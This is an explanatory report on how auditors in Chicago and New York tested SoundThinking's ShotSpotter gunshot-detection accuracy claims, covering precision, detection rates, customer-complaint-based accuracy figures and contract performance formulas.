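# Verifying vendor claims about deployed AI: what the audits of acoustic gunshot detection show

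## How acoustic gunshot detection works and how its errors are counted

Acoustic gunshot detection uses outdoor microphones to pick up the sound of gunfire, locate its source and alert police. The main system on the market is ShotSpotter, which the California company SoundThinking (called ShotSpotter, Inc. until 2023) sells to cities by subscription. A machine classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort sounds by type, discards noises that are unlikely to be shots. Company employees then judge whether the rest are gunfire.

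SoundThinking advertises 97 percent accuracy for ShotSpotter. Auditors in Chicago and New York, who compared alerts with police records, found evidence of a shooting for roughly one alert in ten. The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Much of the argument over ShotSpotter is about which figure should matter to a city and who should do the counting. Customers have the same problem with any AI system whose seller keeps the data. ShotSpotter has run long enough, in enough cities, for outsiders to have tried many ways around this problem.

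### From a bang to a police car

ShotSpotter sensors sit on lamp posts and buildings, typically 15 to 25 per square mile, according to SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Each sensor filters out steady background noise, such as traffic and wind, and reacts to impulsive (short, sharp) sounds, which include gunshots but also firecrackers and backfiring cars. It measures the strength and duration of the pulse and how fast it rises and decays. It sends those measurements to the company's servers, along with the sensor's position and the exact time and angle at which the sound arrived.

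The sound of a gunshot reaches the closest sensors first and the others a fraction of a second later. The software calculates where the sound began from these differences in arrival time, which requires at least three sensors to pick up the same pulse. On average, six to eight sensors contribute, and the extra ones make the location more accurate.

The classifier then weighs the features of the pulse, the distance to the source and the resemblance to known patterns, and removes whatever is obviously not gunfire before any person hears it. Everything else goes to a reviewer at the company's Incident Review Center, which is staffed around the clock in Fremont, California, and Washington, D.C. The reviewer listens to the recording and looks at the waveform, the number of sensors that took part and the direction of the sound. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New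 York City Police Department’s Oversight*, the reviewer can confirm or change the machine's classification, in a step designed to take less than 60 seconds. Most sounds that the sensors detect are dismissed as something other than gunfire.

If the reviewer decides the sound was a gunshot, the police get an alert, which SoundThinking calls a published incident. It gives an approximate address, the time and the number of shots, and sometimes notes that there may be several shooters or an automatic weapon. The company says the alert typically arrives about 45 seconds after the gunfire. In New York, the alert goes through the police department's operations division to precinct officers' phones, and the officers may then drive to the spot to look for casings, victims and witnesses.

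The company trains and tests the classifier on a large database of what it describes as known gunfire and other sounds, and it keeps adding incidents that its own reviewers have classified. If reviewers consistently misclassify one type of firework, for example, their labels could train the classifier to make the same mistake, unless somebody checks the labels against what happened on the street.

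### The vendor, the price and the promises

At the end of 2025, ShotSpotter covered 178 cities and 22 universities and corporations, with over 1,092 square miles under contract. Nearly all the customers are in the United States, and the rest are in South Africa, Uruguay, Brazil and the Bahamas. Police received 200,876 alerts that year, or about 550 a day, according to SoundThinking's *2025 Environmental, Social & Governance Report* (2026). Growth slowed in the first half of 2026, when SoundThinking gained three cities and universities, net of cancellations, compared with nine in the same months of 2025. Its competitors include Flock Safety, which makes license plate readers and a gunshot detector called Raven. Raven appears in *Gunshot Detection*, a guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

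SoundThinking charges for ShotSpotter by the square mile. Dividing ShotSpotter's $67.6 million in annual recurring revenue by the area under contract gives about $62,000 per square mile per year, though discounts make individual contracts differ. New York, the largest customer, paid $45.4 million between August 2014 and June 2023. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its contract for $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Springfield, Illinois, considered a three-year renewal for $1.1 million that October (Gardner Lara, *City Council to weigh ShotSpotter renewal*, 2026).

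Chicago, by contrast, let its contract end in November 2024, which cost the company about $9 million a year in revenue. The city has been arguing about a replacement since. On November 18, 2026, its council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a replacement contract or explain the delay, according to *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026).

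The vendor promises more than accuracy for this money. SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology*, a web page where the company answers its critics, advertises gunshot locations that are 35 percent more precise, emergency medical response that is 30 percent faster, and 78 percent more shell casings recovered. The company also says police found and helped 400 victims in Chicago over five years, 112 in Las Vegas in 2023, and 101 in Oakland in 2020 without a 911 call. The number of lives saved would be smaller, since some of these people would have survived anyway and others might have been found a few minutes later. SoundThinking sells its data as courtroom evidence too. In 2025 its staff wrote 521 detailed forensic reports on shootings and testified as expert witnesses 69 times.

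### Four outcomes and two rates

Any loud sound in the coverage area has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it was gunfire and whether police got an alert. A true alert follows real gunfire. A false alert goes out when no gun was fired, even if no one ever finds out. A missed shooting is real gunfire for which police got no alert, because the sensors did not detect it or because the software or a reviewer dismissed it as another sound. A correct dismissal is a sound other than gunfire, such as a firecracker, for which the system sends no alert.

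Both kinds of error do harm. A false alert sends officers who expect an armed person to a street where there may be only bystanders. If the system misses a shooting, a victim may lie wounded until somebody calls for help. SoundThinking lists both errors among the business risks it must disclose to investors.

Two rates describe how often these errors happen, and each leaves out one of them:

precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

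detection rate = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + missed shootings)

Precision is the share of alerts that were real gunfire. It matters to an officer responding to an alert, but it does not account for missed shootings. Detection rate is the share of real shootings that produced an alert. It matters more to a shooting victim who needs help, but it does not account for false alerts. Either rate is easy to improve by making the other worse. A system that sent an alert for every bang in the city would have a perfect detection rate, but so many of its alerts would be false that it would be useless. Similarly, a reviewer who publishes every doubtful sound will miss few shootings but send police to many fireworks, while a stricter reviewer will send police to fewer false alarms but miss more shootings.

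Precision depends more than most people expect on the base rate, the share of loud sounds that are gunshots. In a made-up example, a city has 10,000 loud sounds, of which 100 are gunshots. The system catches 97 percent of the gunshots and wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 9,900 sounds.

| | A gun was fired | No gun was fired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police get an alert | 97 true alerts | 297 false alerts | 394 |
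| Police get no alert | 3 missed shootings | 9,603 correct dismissals | 9,606 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a system picks up 100 gunshots and 9,900 other sounds, and misclassifies 3 percent of each. Police get 394 alerts, of which 97 are real and 297 are false. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 97 ÷ 394, or about 25 percent. About three alerts in four are false because other sounds are 99 times as common as gunshots.

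This imaginary system catches 97 percent of gunshots, correctly dismisses 97 percent of other sounds, and classifies 97 percent of all 10,000 sounds correctly. A seller could truthfully advertise any of these figures as "accuracy", even though most alerts would send officers to firecrackers or other sounds that aren't gunshots. To reach 97 percent precision as well, the system would have to raise no more than 3 false alerts from the 9,900 other sounds, an error rate about a hundred times lower.

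The base rate also varies. If 1,000 of the 10,000 sounds were gunshots, the same system with the same error rates would send 970 true alerts and 270 false ones, and precision would rise to 78 percent. Identical equipment can therefore have higher precision in one neighborhood than in another, or in March than on the Fourth of July. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate ShotSpotter's own precision. Because a classifier and a human reviewer screen sounds before an alert is sent, its real rate of wrongly flagged sounds may be far below 3 percent. A buyer cannot work out the share of alerts that are real from a figure like 97 percent without knowing what the figure counts and how common gunfire is among the sounds.

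### Why ground truth is scarce

Filling in the table for a real city requires ground truth, which is a record of what happened, obtained independently of the system under test. Such a record is seldom complete for gunfire. Many shots hit nobody, and many prompt no call to 911. Even when someone did fire a gun, officers may find no evidence of it. They may arrive late or have little time to search. The shooter may have picked up the casings, or used a revolver, which does not eject any. Witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. SoundThinking gave most of these reasons, which are good ones, in its reply to Chicago's inspector general, as summarized in the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024).

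Police therefore sort alerts into three groups. An alert is confirmed if police record evidence of a shooting, such as casings, a victim, a witness or video. It is unfounded if they conclude that it was not gunfire, and unconfirmed if they find nothing that settles the matter. In June 2023 New York police responded to 940 alerts, of which the New York City Comptroller's auditors counted 122 as confirmed, 47 as unfounded and 771 as unconfirmed. These records don't show whether the system performed well that month, because its precision could have been anywhere from 13 percent, if none of the unconfirmed alerts was a real shot, to 95 percent, if all of them were.

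SoundThinking treats the alert, with its audio recording, time and location, as digital evidence that a gun was fired. The recording is evidence that an independent expert could assess, but the company cannot use an alert to prove that the same alert was correct. If it could, every alert would count as true, and precision would be 100 percent even if no guns had been fired.

The same circularity affects the company's claim that people fail to report about 80 percent of gunfire to 911, which it uses to explain why cities need the product. SoundThinking attributes the figure to a 2016 Brookings Institution report that used data from ShotSpotter and its customers, and describes it as a share of the gunshots that the system detected. Any firecrackers that the system mistook for gunshots and nobody reported would count as unreported shootings. A few pages later, the company repeats the figure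 without that qualification, as if it applied to all gunshots.

Calls to 911 are independent of the sensors, but they are also an incomplete record of gunfire. Durham, North Carolina, ran a 12-month pilot of ShotSpotter from late 2022. Researchers at Duke University analyzed the results, and the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor also summarizes them. Police in the pilot area received 1,447 notifications of gunfire. ShotSpotter alone produced 57 percent of them and 911 callers alone 28 percent; only 15 percent came from both. Police confirmed 282 of the notifications. The published percentages imply that they confirmed about 9 percent of those that came only from ShotSpotter, 28 percent of those that came only from callers and 44 percent of those that came from both.

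The Durham percentages cannot show whether most of the lone alerts were false or were real gunfire that left no evidence anyone found. People are more likely to call when they see someone fall or a car speed away, and those are also the shootings that leave evidence. Shots fired into the air at 3 a.m. may prompt no call and leave no casing that anyone can find in the dark.

Neither the police nor the company has all the information needed to count the errors. The police know what they found at the scene, but they get no alert for sounds that the company dismissed. The company has recordings of those sounds but depends on its customers to learn what happened on the street. It deletes the audio on its sensors after 30 hours, so if the sensors never registered a shooting as an incident, an auditor who hears of it a week later will presumably have no recording to check.

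No single check gets around all of this. The checks that outsiders have used, or could use, each recover a part of the table or test a promise directly:

- find out what the 97 percent figure counts and where its data come from
- read the contract to see which errors cost the vendor money
- compare alerts with what officers find at the scene
- start from known shootings and look for the ones that produced no alert
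- fire guns at known places and times and see what the system reports
- trace what human reviewers change after the machine's first output
- use court cases to get at records and question the company's witnesses
- measure response times, evidence and survival, with and without the system
- choose a checker who does not depend on the vendor, and write the tests into the contract
- try the same questions on the test scores and safety claims of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day

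## Finding out what the 97 percent accuracy figure counts

The 97 percent figure comes from counting customer complaints. Police departments tell SoundThinking when they think an alert was wrong or that a shooting produced no alert. The company looks into each report and records an error if it agrees. Every other alert counts as correct, whether or not anyone checked it.

The company has said openly that the 97 percent figure comes directly from police departments. ShotSpotter (2021), as it was then called, gave this explanation in response to a press report suggesting that its marketing or sales staff had produced its accuracy rates. Its advertising doesn't mention how much the figure depends on whether those departments report errors.

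### What the auditors checked

SoundThinking commissioned Edgeworth Analytics, a data consultancy, to audit the figure. Edgeworth Analytics announced the first audit in July 2021, alongside a critique of a study by Northwestern University's MacArthur Justice Center. The second, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), covers 2019 to 2021. The third, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), by its sister company Edgeworth Economics, adds 2022.

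| Year | Alerts sent to all customers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 146,804 | 97.42% |
| 2020 | 233,966 | 97.70% |
| 2021 | 291,726 | 97.82% |
| 2022 | 270,367 | 97.63% |

For the first three years combined, Edgeworth put accuracy at 97.69 percent and false alerts at 0.36 percent. That is about 2,400 false alerts among 672,496, and roughly 15,500 errors in total. The other 13,000 or so errors were shootings that the system missed or put in the wrong place. The false alert rate was again 0.36 percent in 2022. SoundThinking advertises 97 percent accuracy and a 0.5 percent false alert rate, both slightly worse than its audited results.

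Edgeworth got all its data from the company: the number of alerts by location, the possible errors customers had reported, the company's ruling on each one, and several sample "scorecards", the monthly summaries customers receive. It checked that the scorecards matched the underlying data, then recalculated the rates. It describes no interviews with police and no review of recordings. The audits are good evidence that the company added up its records correctly and that it accepted few complaints. They don't test whether the remaining alerts were gunfire.

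SoundThinking nevertheless uses them as if they did. On its web page *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system*, the company cites Edgeworth's "0.5%" and names no test. In its reply to a letter about the technology, it calls 97 percent its "actual accuracy rate", as opposed to the 90 percent it guarantees by contract. In August 2026 its product page still had "97%" in its headline figures, without a source, a time period or a definition. Edgeworth does not appear to have published an edition with data from after 2022.

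An older study that the company cites has a similar weakness. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) describes a 2011 report based on interviews that asked police staff, among other things, what percentage of alerts they thought were really gunshots. The report concluded that missed shootings were "very rare". Max is not neutral, since he heads the forensic science division of the Cook County public defender's office, which represents people charged on ShotSpotter evidence. But he is right that asking officers for their impressions cannot establish an error rate.

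### From a bad alert to a recorded error

When a customer reports a possible error, the company opens a ticket and reviews the incident. Edgeworth lists five ways in which the review can end:

- The alert was false. The company calls this a false positive.
- The sensors detected real gunfire, but the company did not send an alert for it. The company calls this a false negative.
- The sensors failed to detect real gunfire. The company calls this a missed incident.
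- The alert placed the gunfire more than 25 meters from where it happened.
- The customer was mistaken, or the system was never meant to detect the gunfire in question, because it was indoors, outside the coverage area or from a small-caliber gun.

The last outcome does not count as an error. It is reasonable to exclude indoor gunfire from a test of an outdoor system, but the company decides which shootings qualify, and Edgeworth does not publish how many complaints were turned down. Edgeworth also defines small caliber as "less than 25mm", which, read literally, would exclude practically every handgun and rifle. It presumably meant .25 caliber, or about 6 millimeters. The 2023 edition repeats this mistake and also gives a number of 2022 alerts after some customers are excluded that is larger than the total.

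Edgeworth does not print its formula for accuracy either. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a rebuttal of an activist group that wants cities to drop the product, gives the one in the company's contracts. It amounts to:

accuracy = 1 − (false alerts + missed shootings) ÷ (alerts + missed shootings)

This accuracy figure combines false alerts and missed shootings in one number, so it is neither precision nor the detection rate. It also counts only errors that reach the company's records. In the made-up city with 97 true alerts, 297 false ones and 3 missed shootings, accuracy by this formula would be 24 percent if the company knew of all 300 errors. If police reported the three missed shootings but only three of the false alerts, it would be 98.5 percent, although three in four alerts would still be false.

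A false alert counts as an error only if an officer concludes that there was no gunfire, rather than just finding nothing at the scene, and records that conclusion. Someone at the department must then report it to the company, and the company must agree. If officers recognized a quarter of false alerts, departments reported a quarter of those, and the company accepted four-fifths of the reports, only 5 percent of false alerts would be counted.

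The headline rate counts an alert as accurate if the customer reports no error, even when the customer was not expected to give feedback. Edgeworth's footnotes identify a few accounts like this, including new customers and pilot programs, which received almost 12,000 alerts between 2019 and 2021. Leaving those alerts out barely changes the rate, which falls to 97.66 percent.

### How much under-reporting could hide

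Let r be the share of false alerts that customers report and the company accepts. If the accepted reports are right, the true share of alerts that are false is:

true false-alert share = 0.36 percent ÷ r

| Share of false alerts that enter the count (r) | True share of alerts that are false | False alerts, 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36% | about 2,400 |
| 50% | 0.72% | about 4,800 |
| 10% | 3.6% | about 24,000 |
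| 5% | 7.2% | about 48,000 |
| 1% | 36% | about 242,000 |

Edgeworth would have published the same 0.36 percent in all of these cases. A buyer who sees only that figure cannot tell a system that is almost never wrong from one that sends police to a false alarm every third time. The 0.36 percent is a minimum, and the buyer needs an estimate of r to learn anything more.

Nobody has measured r, but it seems to have been close to zero in Chicago, one of the company's two largest customers at the time. In 2021 the news outlet The Trace published details of an internal performance overview that a transparency group had obtained through a public records request. According to the article, which the advocacy group Action Center on Race and the Economy reposted, the company counted 20,504 incidents of gunfire in Chicago in the first half of that year. It reported accuracy above 97 percent and no false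 alerts. At the average rate for all customers, there would have been about 74 false alerts. The 20,504 incidents included thousands of alerts for what the company called "probable" gunshots. Daniel Lawrence, who studies police technology at the research organization CNA, told The Trace that the real rate of false alerts was probably higher than the reported one.

The company replied that only a "very small percentage" of probable gunshots turn out to be something else, and that it and the police would rather respond to a probable gunshot than risk ignoring a real one. That policy may well be sensible when someone could be wounded, but it is a reason to expect more false alerts. The overview listed no false alerts.

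Max found another sign in a court case. The company received a subpoena for every notice in which Chicago's police or emergency office had asked it to reclassify an incident in 2020, and it listed 27. The city was receiving tens of thousands of alerts a year.

The 0.36 percent rate also looks low compared with New York's records. In June 2023, the city's police classed 47 alerts as unfounded, which was 5 percent of that month's total and 14 times the average rate in the audits. A single month in one city may be unusual, and officers can wrongly dismiss real gunfire. But the 47 don't include any false alerts among the month's many unconfirmed ones.

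Police can more easily notice a missed shooting when someone was hit, because they have a victim and no alert. In 2023 Chicago police reported missed or wrongly located shootings at least 575 times, according to Type Investigations (2024). The ease of noticing such misses could explain why false alerts make up less than a sixth of the errors in Edgeworth's count. The system may also really miss or misplace shootings more often than it issues false alerts.

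Missed shootings are under-reported too, and the company's own sales argument gives a reason to doubt its accuracy figure. SoundThinking says that 80 to 90 percent of gunfire never leads to a 911 call. If so, police will seldom hear about gunfire that the sensors missed, unless it hit somebody or left damage. If police learn of only one or two in every ten missed shootings, the true number is five to ten times the number they could report. The company could argue that people report far more gunfire than it says, but then cities would have less need for the product.

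SoundThinking also answered the objection that its 911 figure counts every alert as a gunshot by offering the 97 percent as proof that "virtually every ShotSpotter alert actually is a gunshot." But the 97 percent is based on nearly the same assumption, so it cannot support that answer.

### Why Edgeworth's robustness check does not settle it

Edgeworth's result depended on customers' reports, and some customers report much less than others. A busy city that rarely reports errors could make the system look more accurate than it is. Edgeworth therefore looked at the customers at or below the 5th percentile of reporting, and then at or below the 10th.

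In one version of the check, Edgeworth removed these customers. In another, it kept them, assumed they had reported as many possible errors as the customer at the 5th or 10th percentile, and counted all the additional reports as real errors. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both versions. The largest drop in its table, for 2019, was from 97.39 to 96.65 percent, slightly below the advertised 97. Edgeworth says the differences were not statistically significant. It also found that no single customer had much effect on the total.

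This is a fair test of whether a few unusually quiet customers distort the average. It cannot detect under-reporting by all customers, because it compares the quiet ones only with others that may also report very little. Suppose ten cities each get 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are false. Nine cities report 3 false alerts each, and the tenth reports none, so the recorded false-alert rate is 27 in 10,000, or 0.27 percent. Removing the tenth city, or assuming that it reported 3 like the others, raises the rate only to 0.30 percent, so the result looks robust even though the true rate is 30 percent.

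Statistical significance doesn't help with this either. It concerns whether a difference could be due to chance, but officers who never send in a report leave the same gap in the data every month.

A better check would compare the error rates of customers known to investigate every alert and record the outcome with everyone else's. Picking the customers that complain most would not be enough, since they might complain more because their systems work worse. Edgeworth had data on how many errors each customer reported, but not on how thoroughly each one looked for them.

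In *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter*, Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) object more broadly that customer error reports cannot replace testing. Matthews is a computer scientist at Clarkson University, and Murray and Dean verify software for TestPros. They want independent testers to measure both false alerts and missed shootings under realistic conditions, as is routine for medical devices and aircraft software.

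### Would customers complain?

SoundThinking's main defense is that police have good reason to report errors. Its contracts guarantee at least 90 percent accuracy, and fees go down if accuracy falls below that. It says departments normally report errors instead of confirming every correct alert, and that it encourages them to report errors. The company answers "Not true" to the charge that Chicago reported no false alerts for six months in 2021, but it does not say how many the city reported.

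The incentive to report errors is weaker than it sounds, because a city gets money back only if the errors it documents exceed a threshold. With 20,504 alerts in six months, Chicago would have needed more than 2,000 accepted reports of false alerts to bring accuracy below 90 percent by the company's formula, and each report would have taken somebody's time. A department might make the effort if it thinks the system is failing badly, but it has little to gain if it only suspects a fair number of false alarms.

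The company is also inconsistent about how widely the guarantee applies. In a letter to New York's Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) called that city's 90 percent requirement stricter than any other customer's. Two months earlier, it had said its ShotSpotter contracts guarantee at least 90 percent.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, a response to the city's inspector general, argues that officers who kept going to dead ends would soon lose confidence in the alerts, and that Chicago's police had given no sign that false alerts were a continuing problem. The MacArthur Justice Center's *Research Findings* page, part of a campaign against the product, agrees that the police did not complain, but says they stayed silent even when they found nothing. It concludes that the accuracy claim is "just a tally of customer complaints".

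Some departments lost confidence in ShotSpotter. Max lists Broward County, Florida, which dropped it in 2011 because of false alarms, and Fall River, Massachusetts, whose police chief complained in 2018 of false alarms and missed shootings. But the company reports that it keeps 99 percent of its customers, so most departments evidently find the system worth having. They could find it useful even if many alerts were false, as long as others led them to victims or shell casings. Officers can't easily learn the error rate from experience, because an empty street after a firecracker looks much like an empty street after a shot into the air.

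### Questions to ask of any accuracy figure

SoundThinking sets a high standard for other people's statistics. In 2026 its chief executive, Ralph Clark, criticized a University of Chicago analysis of police response times for having no peer review, no written method and headline numbers that could not be reproduced from its data. In SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, Clark also said that researchers with doubtful data should run the analysis with and without them and report both results. Those are good standards for an accuracy figure as well. A buyer could begin with these questions:

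- What is in the numerator? Ask for separate counts of false alerts, missed shootings and location errors, and whether "correct" means that somebody confirmed the alert or that nobody objected.
- What is in the denominator? A rate for all alerts says little if people checked only a few of them. Ask how many they checked, and for the rate among those.
- Who looks for errors? Find out whether they have the time, the evidence and a reason to report what they find, and how many customers reported nothing.
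- Who rules on a disputed case? If it is the seller, ask how many complaints it rejected and whether an outsider can review the recordings.
- What does the figure exclude? Get the exclusions in writing, with the number of cases under each, and ask for the result with those cases put back in.

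## Checking which errors the contract counts: New York's audit

New York's contract for ShotSpotter sets a performance target that doesn't count false alerts. The city gets some money back if the system misses too many shootings, but not if it repeatedly sends officers to firecrackers. The New York City Comptroller, the elected official who audits the city's agencies, pointed this out in a June 2024 audit of the police department's oversight of the contract from July 2020 to June 2023.

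The auditors first checked the company's bills, which were correct, although the police took 94 days on average to pay them. They then checked the department's statement that the sensors had gone where shootings were most common, and found it broadly true. The first sensors covered 14 precincts in Brooklyn and the Bronx, the boroughs with the most shootings, though five other precincts with high numbers had to wait until 2016 or later. The auditors had to work from maps of the coverage areas because the police don't know exactly where the sensors are. They found much more to criticize in how the department judged whether the system worked.

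### A target for missed shootings

When the police renewed the contract in 2021, they added a service-level agreement, a clause with a performance target and a penalty for missing it. Since March 2022, ShotSpotter has had to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the coverage area and place it within 25 meters of where it happened. Guns with silencers and rounds of .25 caliber or less don't count. Each borough gets a monthly score:

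score = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

Missed shootings include "missed incidents", which the sensors did not detect, and "false negatives", which the company dismissed. The company supplies the number of alerts, and the police count the misses they learn about from 911 callers and patrols. A missed shooting that nobody reports therefore doesn't lower the score.

If a borough scores below 90 percent in at least two months of a quarter, the city gets a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The credit ranges from about $21,000 for Staten Island to $119,000 for Brooklyn. In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) said it could lose at most about $1.1 million a year. From April 2022 to June 2024 it paid $90,756, or about 0.5 percent of its fees for the period. Three of the four credits were for Manhattan and one was for Staten Island.

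Manhattan fell short in 8 months of 2022, and in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. SoundThinking blamed street noise, dense building and the type of construction in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors there. Scoring each borough separately helped the city see these failures, which would hardly have shown in a citywide figure because Manhattan has only 7 of the 90 square miles under contract. SoundThinking says its other customers use a citywide figure.

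The auditors wrote that every other borough met the target throughout 2022, but the company's own table shows that only the Bronx did in July. Brooklyn, Queens and Staten Island scored between 81 and 86 percent. These misses cost the company nothing that quarter because each of the three had only one bad month.

### How a false alert raises the score

In January 2022, police in Manhattan received 102 alerts. The sensors missed 18 known shootings, and the company wrongly dismissed 2 more:

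102 ÷ (102 + 18 + 2) = 84 percent

That is below the target, although the penalty clause had not yet taken effect. Now suppose the company had sent 100 more alerts that month, all of them for firecrackers:

202 ÷ (202 + 18 + 2) = 91 percent

Manhattan would have passed. Officers would have made a hundred pointless trips, and the system would have caught no more shootings than before.

The formula would give the detection rate if it counted only true alerts. Because it counts every alert, false alerts can raise the score while the detection rate stays the same. In this example, 78 false alerts would have been enough to reach 90 percent. The company could also have reached 90 percent honestly by detecting 8 of the 20 shootings it missed.

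The formula matters even if nobody invents alerts. A reviewer who can't tell whether a sound was a gunshot will raise the score by publishing it, whatever it was. Dismissing it can't raise the score, and will lower it if the sound was a gunshot and the police find out. In a press release about the audit, *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024), the New York City Comptroller's office called this "a strong incentive to over-report loud noises". The auditors showed that the incentive exists, but not that reviewers act on it.

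The omission is odd because the general formula SoundThinking describes for its contracts counts false alerts as errors. Under that formula, Manhattan would have scored 46 percent with the 100 invented alerts, provided the police reported them all. New York's requirement is more lenient about false alerts than the general formula, though SoundThinking calls it the company's strictest, which may be true of the borough-by-borough scoring.

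### What the police found at the scene

The auditors checked what the contract score left out by using a spreadsheet in which the police department's Operations Division records the result of each alert. They started with July 2022, because it had the lowest contract score, and September 2022, because it was the latest month available. After seeing how few alerts the police had confirmed, they added the first six months of 2023.

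The counts below come from the New York City Comptroller, and the contract scores from SoundThinking's letter.

| Month | Alerts | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Contract scores, lowest to highest borough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 788 | 161 | 20% | 81–91% |
| September 2022 | 993 | 169 | 17% | 88–96% |
| January 2023 | 1,115 | 129 | 12% | 93–97% |
| February 2023 | 1,074 | 99 | 9% | 91–96% |
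| March 2023 | 1,239 | 104 | 8% | 94–98% |
| April 2023 | 1,127 | 144 | 13% | 94–98% |
| May 2023 | 1,041 | 127 | 12% | 93–100% |
| June 2023 | 940 | 122 | 13% | 90–97% |

Over the eight months, the police confirmed 1,055 of 8,317 alerts, or 13 percent. The month with the worst contract scores had the highest share of confirmed alerts. In March 2023, when every borough scored at least 94 percent, the police confirmed only one alert in twelve. That month had 57 percent more alerts than July 2022 but 35 percent fewer confirmed shootings.

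We would expect this pattern if the company had become more willing to send doubtful alerts, but the pattern doesn't prove that it had. The auditors did not pick the months at random and cautioned that their results could not be projected to other periods. The number of shootings also changes with the seasons. The table does show that a city's contract score can improve while its officers find nothing on a growing share of their trips.

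The definition of "confirmed" is fairly generous. An alert counts if police found a gun, casings, video, a victim or an eyewitness, or made an arrest on the spot, but also if it matched a 911 call reporting a shooting. If a firecracker set off an alert and a neighbor reported it to 911 as a shooting, it could therefore count as a confirmed shooting.

The auditors also estimated how long officers spent on alerts they did not confirm in June 2023. They estimated an average of 20 minutes on each of the 47 unfounded alerts and 32 minutes on each of the 771 unconfirmed ones, for a total of 426.9 hours. That is about 36 twelve-hour shifts, or twice as many if officers went in pairs. The estimate leaves out travel time and relies on when officers reported the outcome to the dispatcher, which could be before or after they left the scene.

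The auditors called these hours a potential waste. The police replied that patrol officers already on duty handle the alerts, so nobody is called in on overtime. But those officers can't be elsewhere while they search for casings. On the other hand, 426.9 hours is only about 14 hours a day across the whole city, and time spent looking for evidence of a real shooting isn't wasted just because the search fails.

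Of the 122 shootings that police confirmed in June 2023, 89 had also prompted a 911 call. The other 33, which made up 3.5 percent of the month's alerts, are the audit's best evidence of ShotSpotter's value, since the police might not have learned of them otherwise. These counts can't test the company's claim that most gunfire goes unreported. A 911 call is enough to confirm an alert, so reported shootings are bound to be over-represented among the confirmed ones.

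### How much faster than a 911 call

The police department's main argument for ShotSpotter is speed, and the Comptroller's office says the company markets a five-minute advantage over emergency calls. Public figures for September 2022 show a similar gap, but they compare ShotSpotter alerts with "critical" 911 calls, which include robberies, burglaries and knife attacks. Officers took about four minutes to reach the scene of an alert and almost nine to respond to a critical call.

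The auditors therefore compared alerts only with 911 calls about shots fired outdoors. In June 2023, officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a call, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds.

The police objected that this comparison starts when someone calls 911, although people may take minutes to pick up the phone. That is a good objection, but the alert figure starts late too. It leaves out the average of 43 seconds that ShotSpotter needed to send the alert. If d is the average time between the shot and the call, then:

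time saved = (d + 5 min 28 s) − (43 s + 3 min 50 s) = d + 55 seconds

The time ShotSpotter saves depends on how long callers wait, which nobody in the dispute had measured. If they wait 43 seconds, the auditors' figure is right. If they wait two minutes, ShotSpotter saves almost three minutes. Callers would have to wait more than four minutes on average for it to save five.

SoundThinking also pointed out that the alerts and the calls weren't necessarily about the same shootings. Officers might reach one group faster simply because they were closer. To avoid this problem, the police could take the 89 confirmed shootings with both an alert and a call, and measure how much earlier the alert came than the first call.

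In the same letter, the company rejected the comparison method but defended the resulting "nearly 30%" improvement as important for people who might bleed to death within minutes. Saving a minute and a half could well matter to such a victim, but it is much less than five minutes, and the auditors measured when police arrived, not when medical treatment began.

### The replies

The police argued that the number of confirmed shootings was too low because their spreadsheet records only the first investigation at the scene, and detectives may later find a video or a witness. The department said that most alerts lead to a formal report and a follow-up by detectives, but it does not update the spreadsheet with what they find. The auditors' data therefore lacks these later findings, which only the police can supply. Half of June 2023's alerts would be confirmed only if detectives had later found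 evidence for 348 of the 771 unconfirmed ones. The department could check a sample of these cases to see whether detectives found evidence at close to that rate.

It also argued that the presence of officers responding to an alert discourages crime, while conceding that the effect is "difficult to quantify". Even if the effect is real, it doesn't depend on the alert being right. Officers sent to a firecracker, or to the same neighborhoods on an ordinary patrol, would deter as much crime as officers sent to a gunshot. The argument may justify more patrols, but it gives no reason to pay for sensors to direct them. It also leaves out the risk of sending officers who expect to meet a gunman.

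The department had a better point about the auditors' call for "more meaningful performance standards". It said it was open to suggestions but had not received one. The auditors could have proposed counting unfounded alerts as errors, which would require no new data. In June 2023, unfounded alerts alone made up 5 percent of all alerts, half of the 10 percent error rate that a 90 percent target allows. The Bronx's score that month rounded to 90 percent, so counting even a few unfounded alerts there would probably have put it below the target.

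SoundThinking's main complaint was that the auditors had treated a lack of evidence as proof that no gun was fired. *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024), by the company's chief executive and two board members, one of them a former New York police commissioner, called this the audit's "central flaw". The audit mostly avoids the mistake because it separates unconfirmed alerts from unfounded ones. Comptroller Brad Lander did not always make this distinction in public. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (New York City Comptroller, 2025), he said that false positives send officers to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". The auditors' data don't support that, because in June 2023 the police had concluded that 5 percent of alerts were not gunfire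 and did not know whether another 82 percent were.

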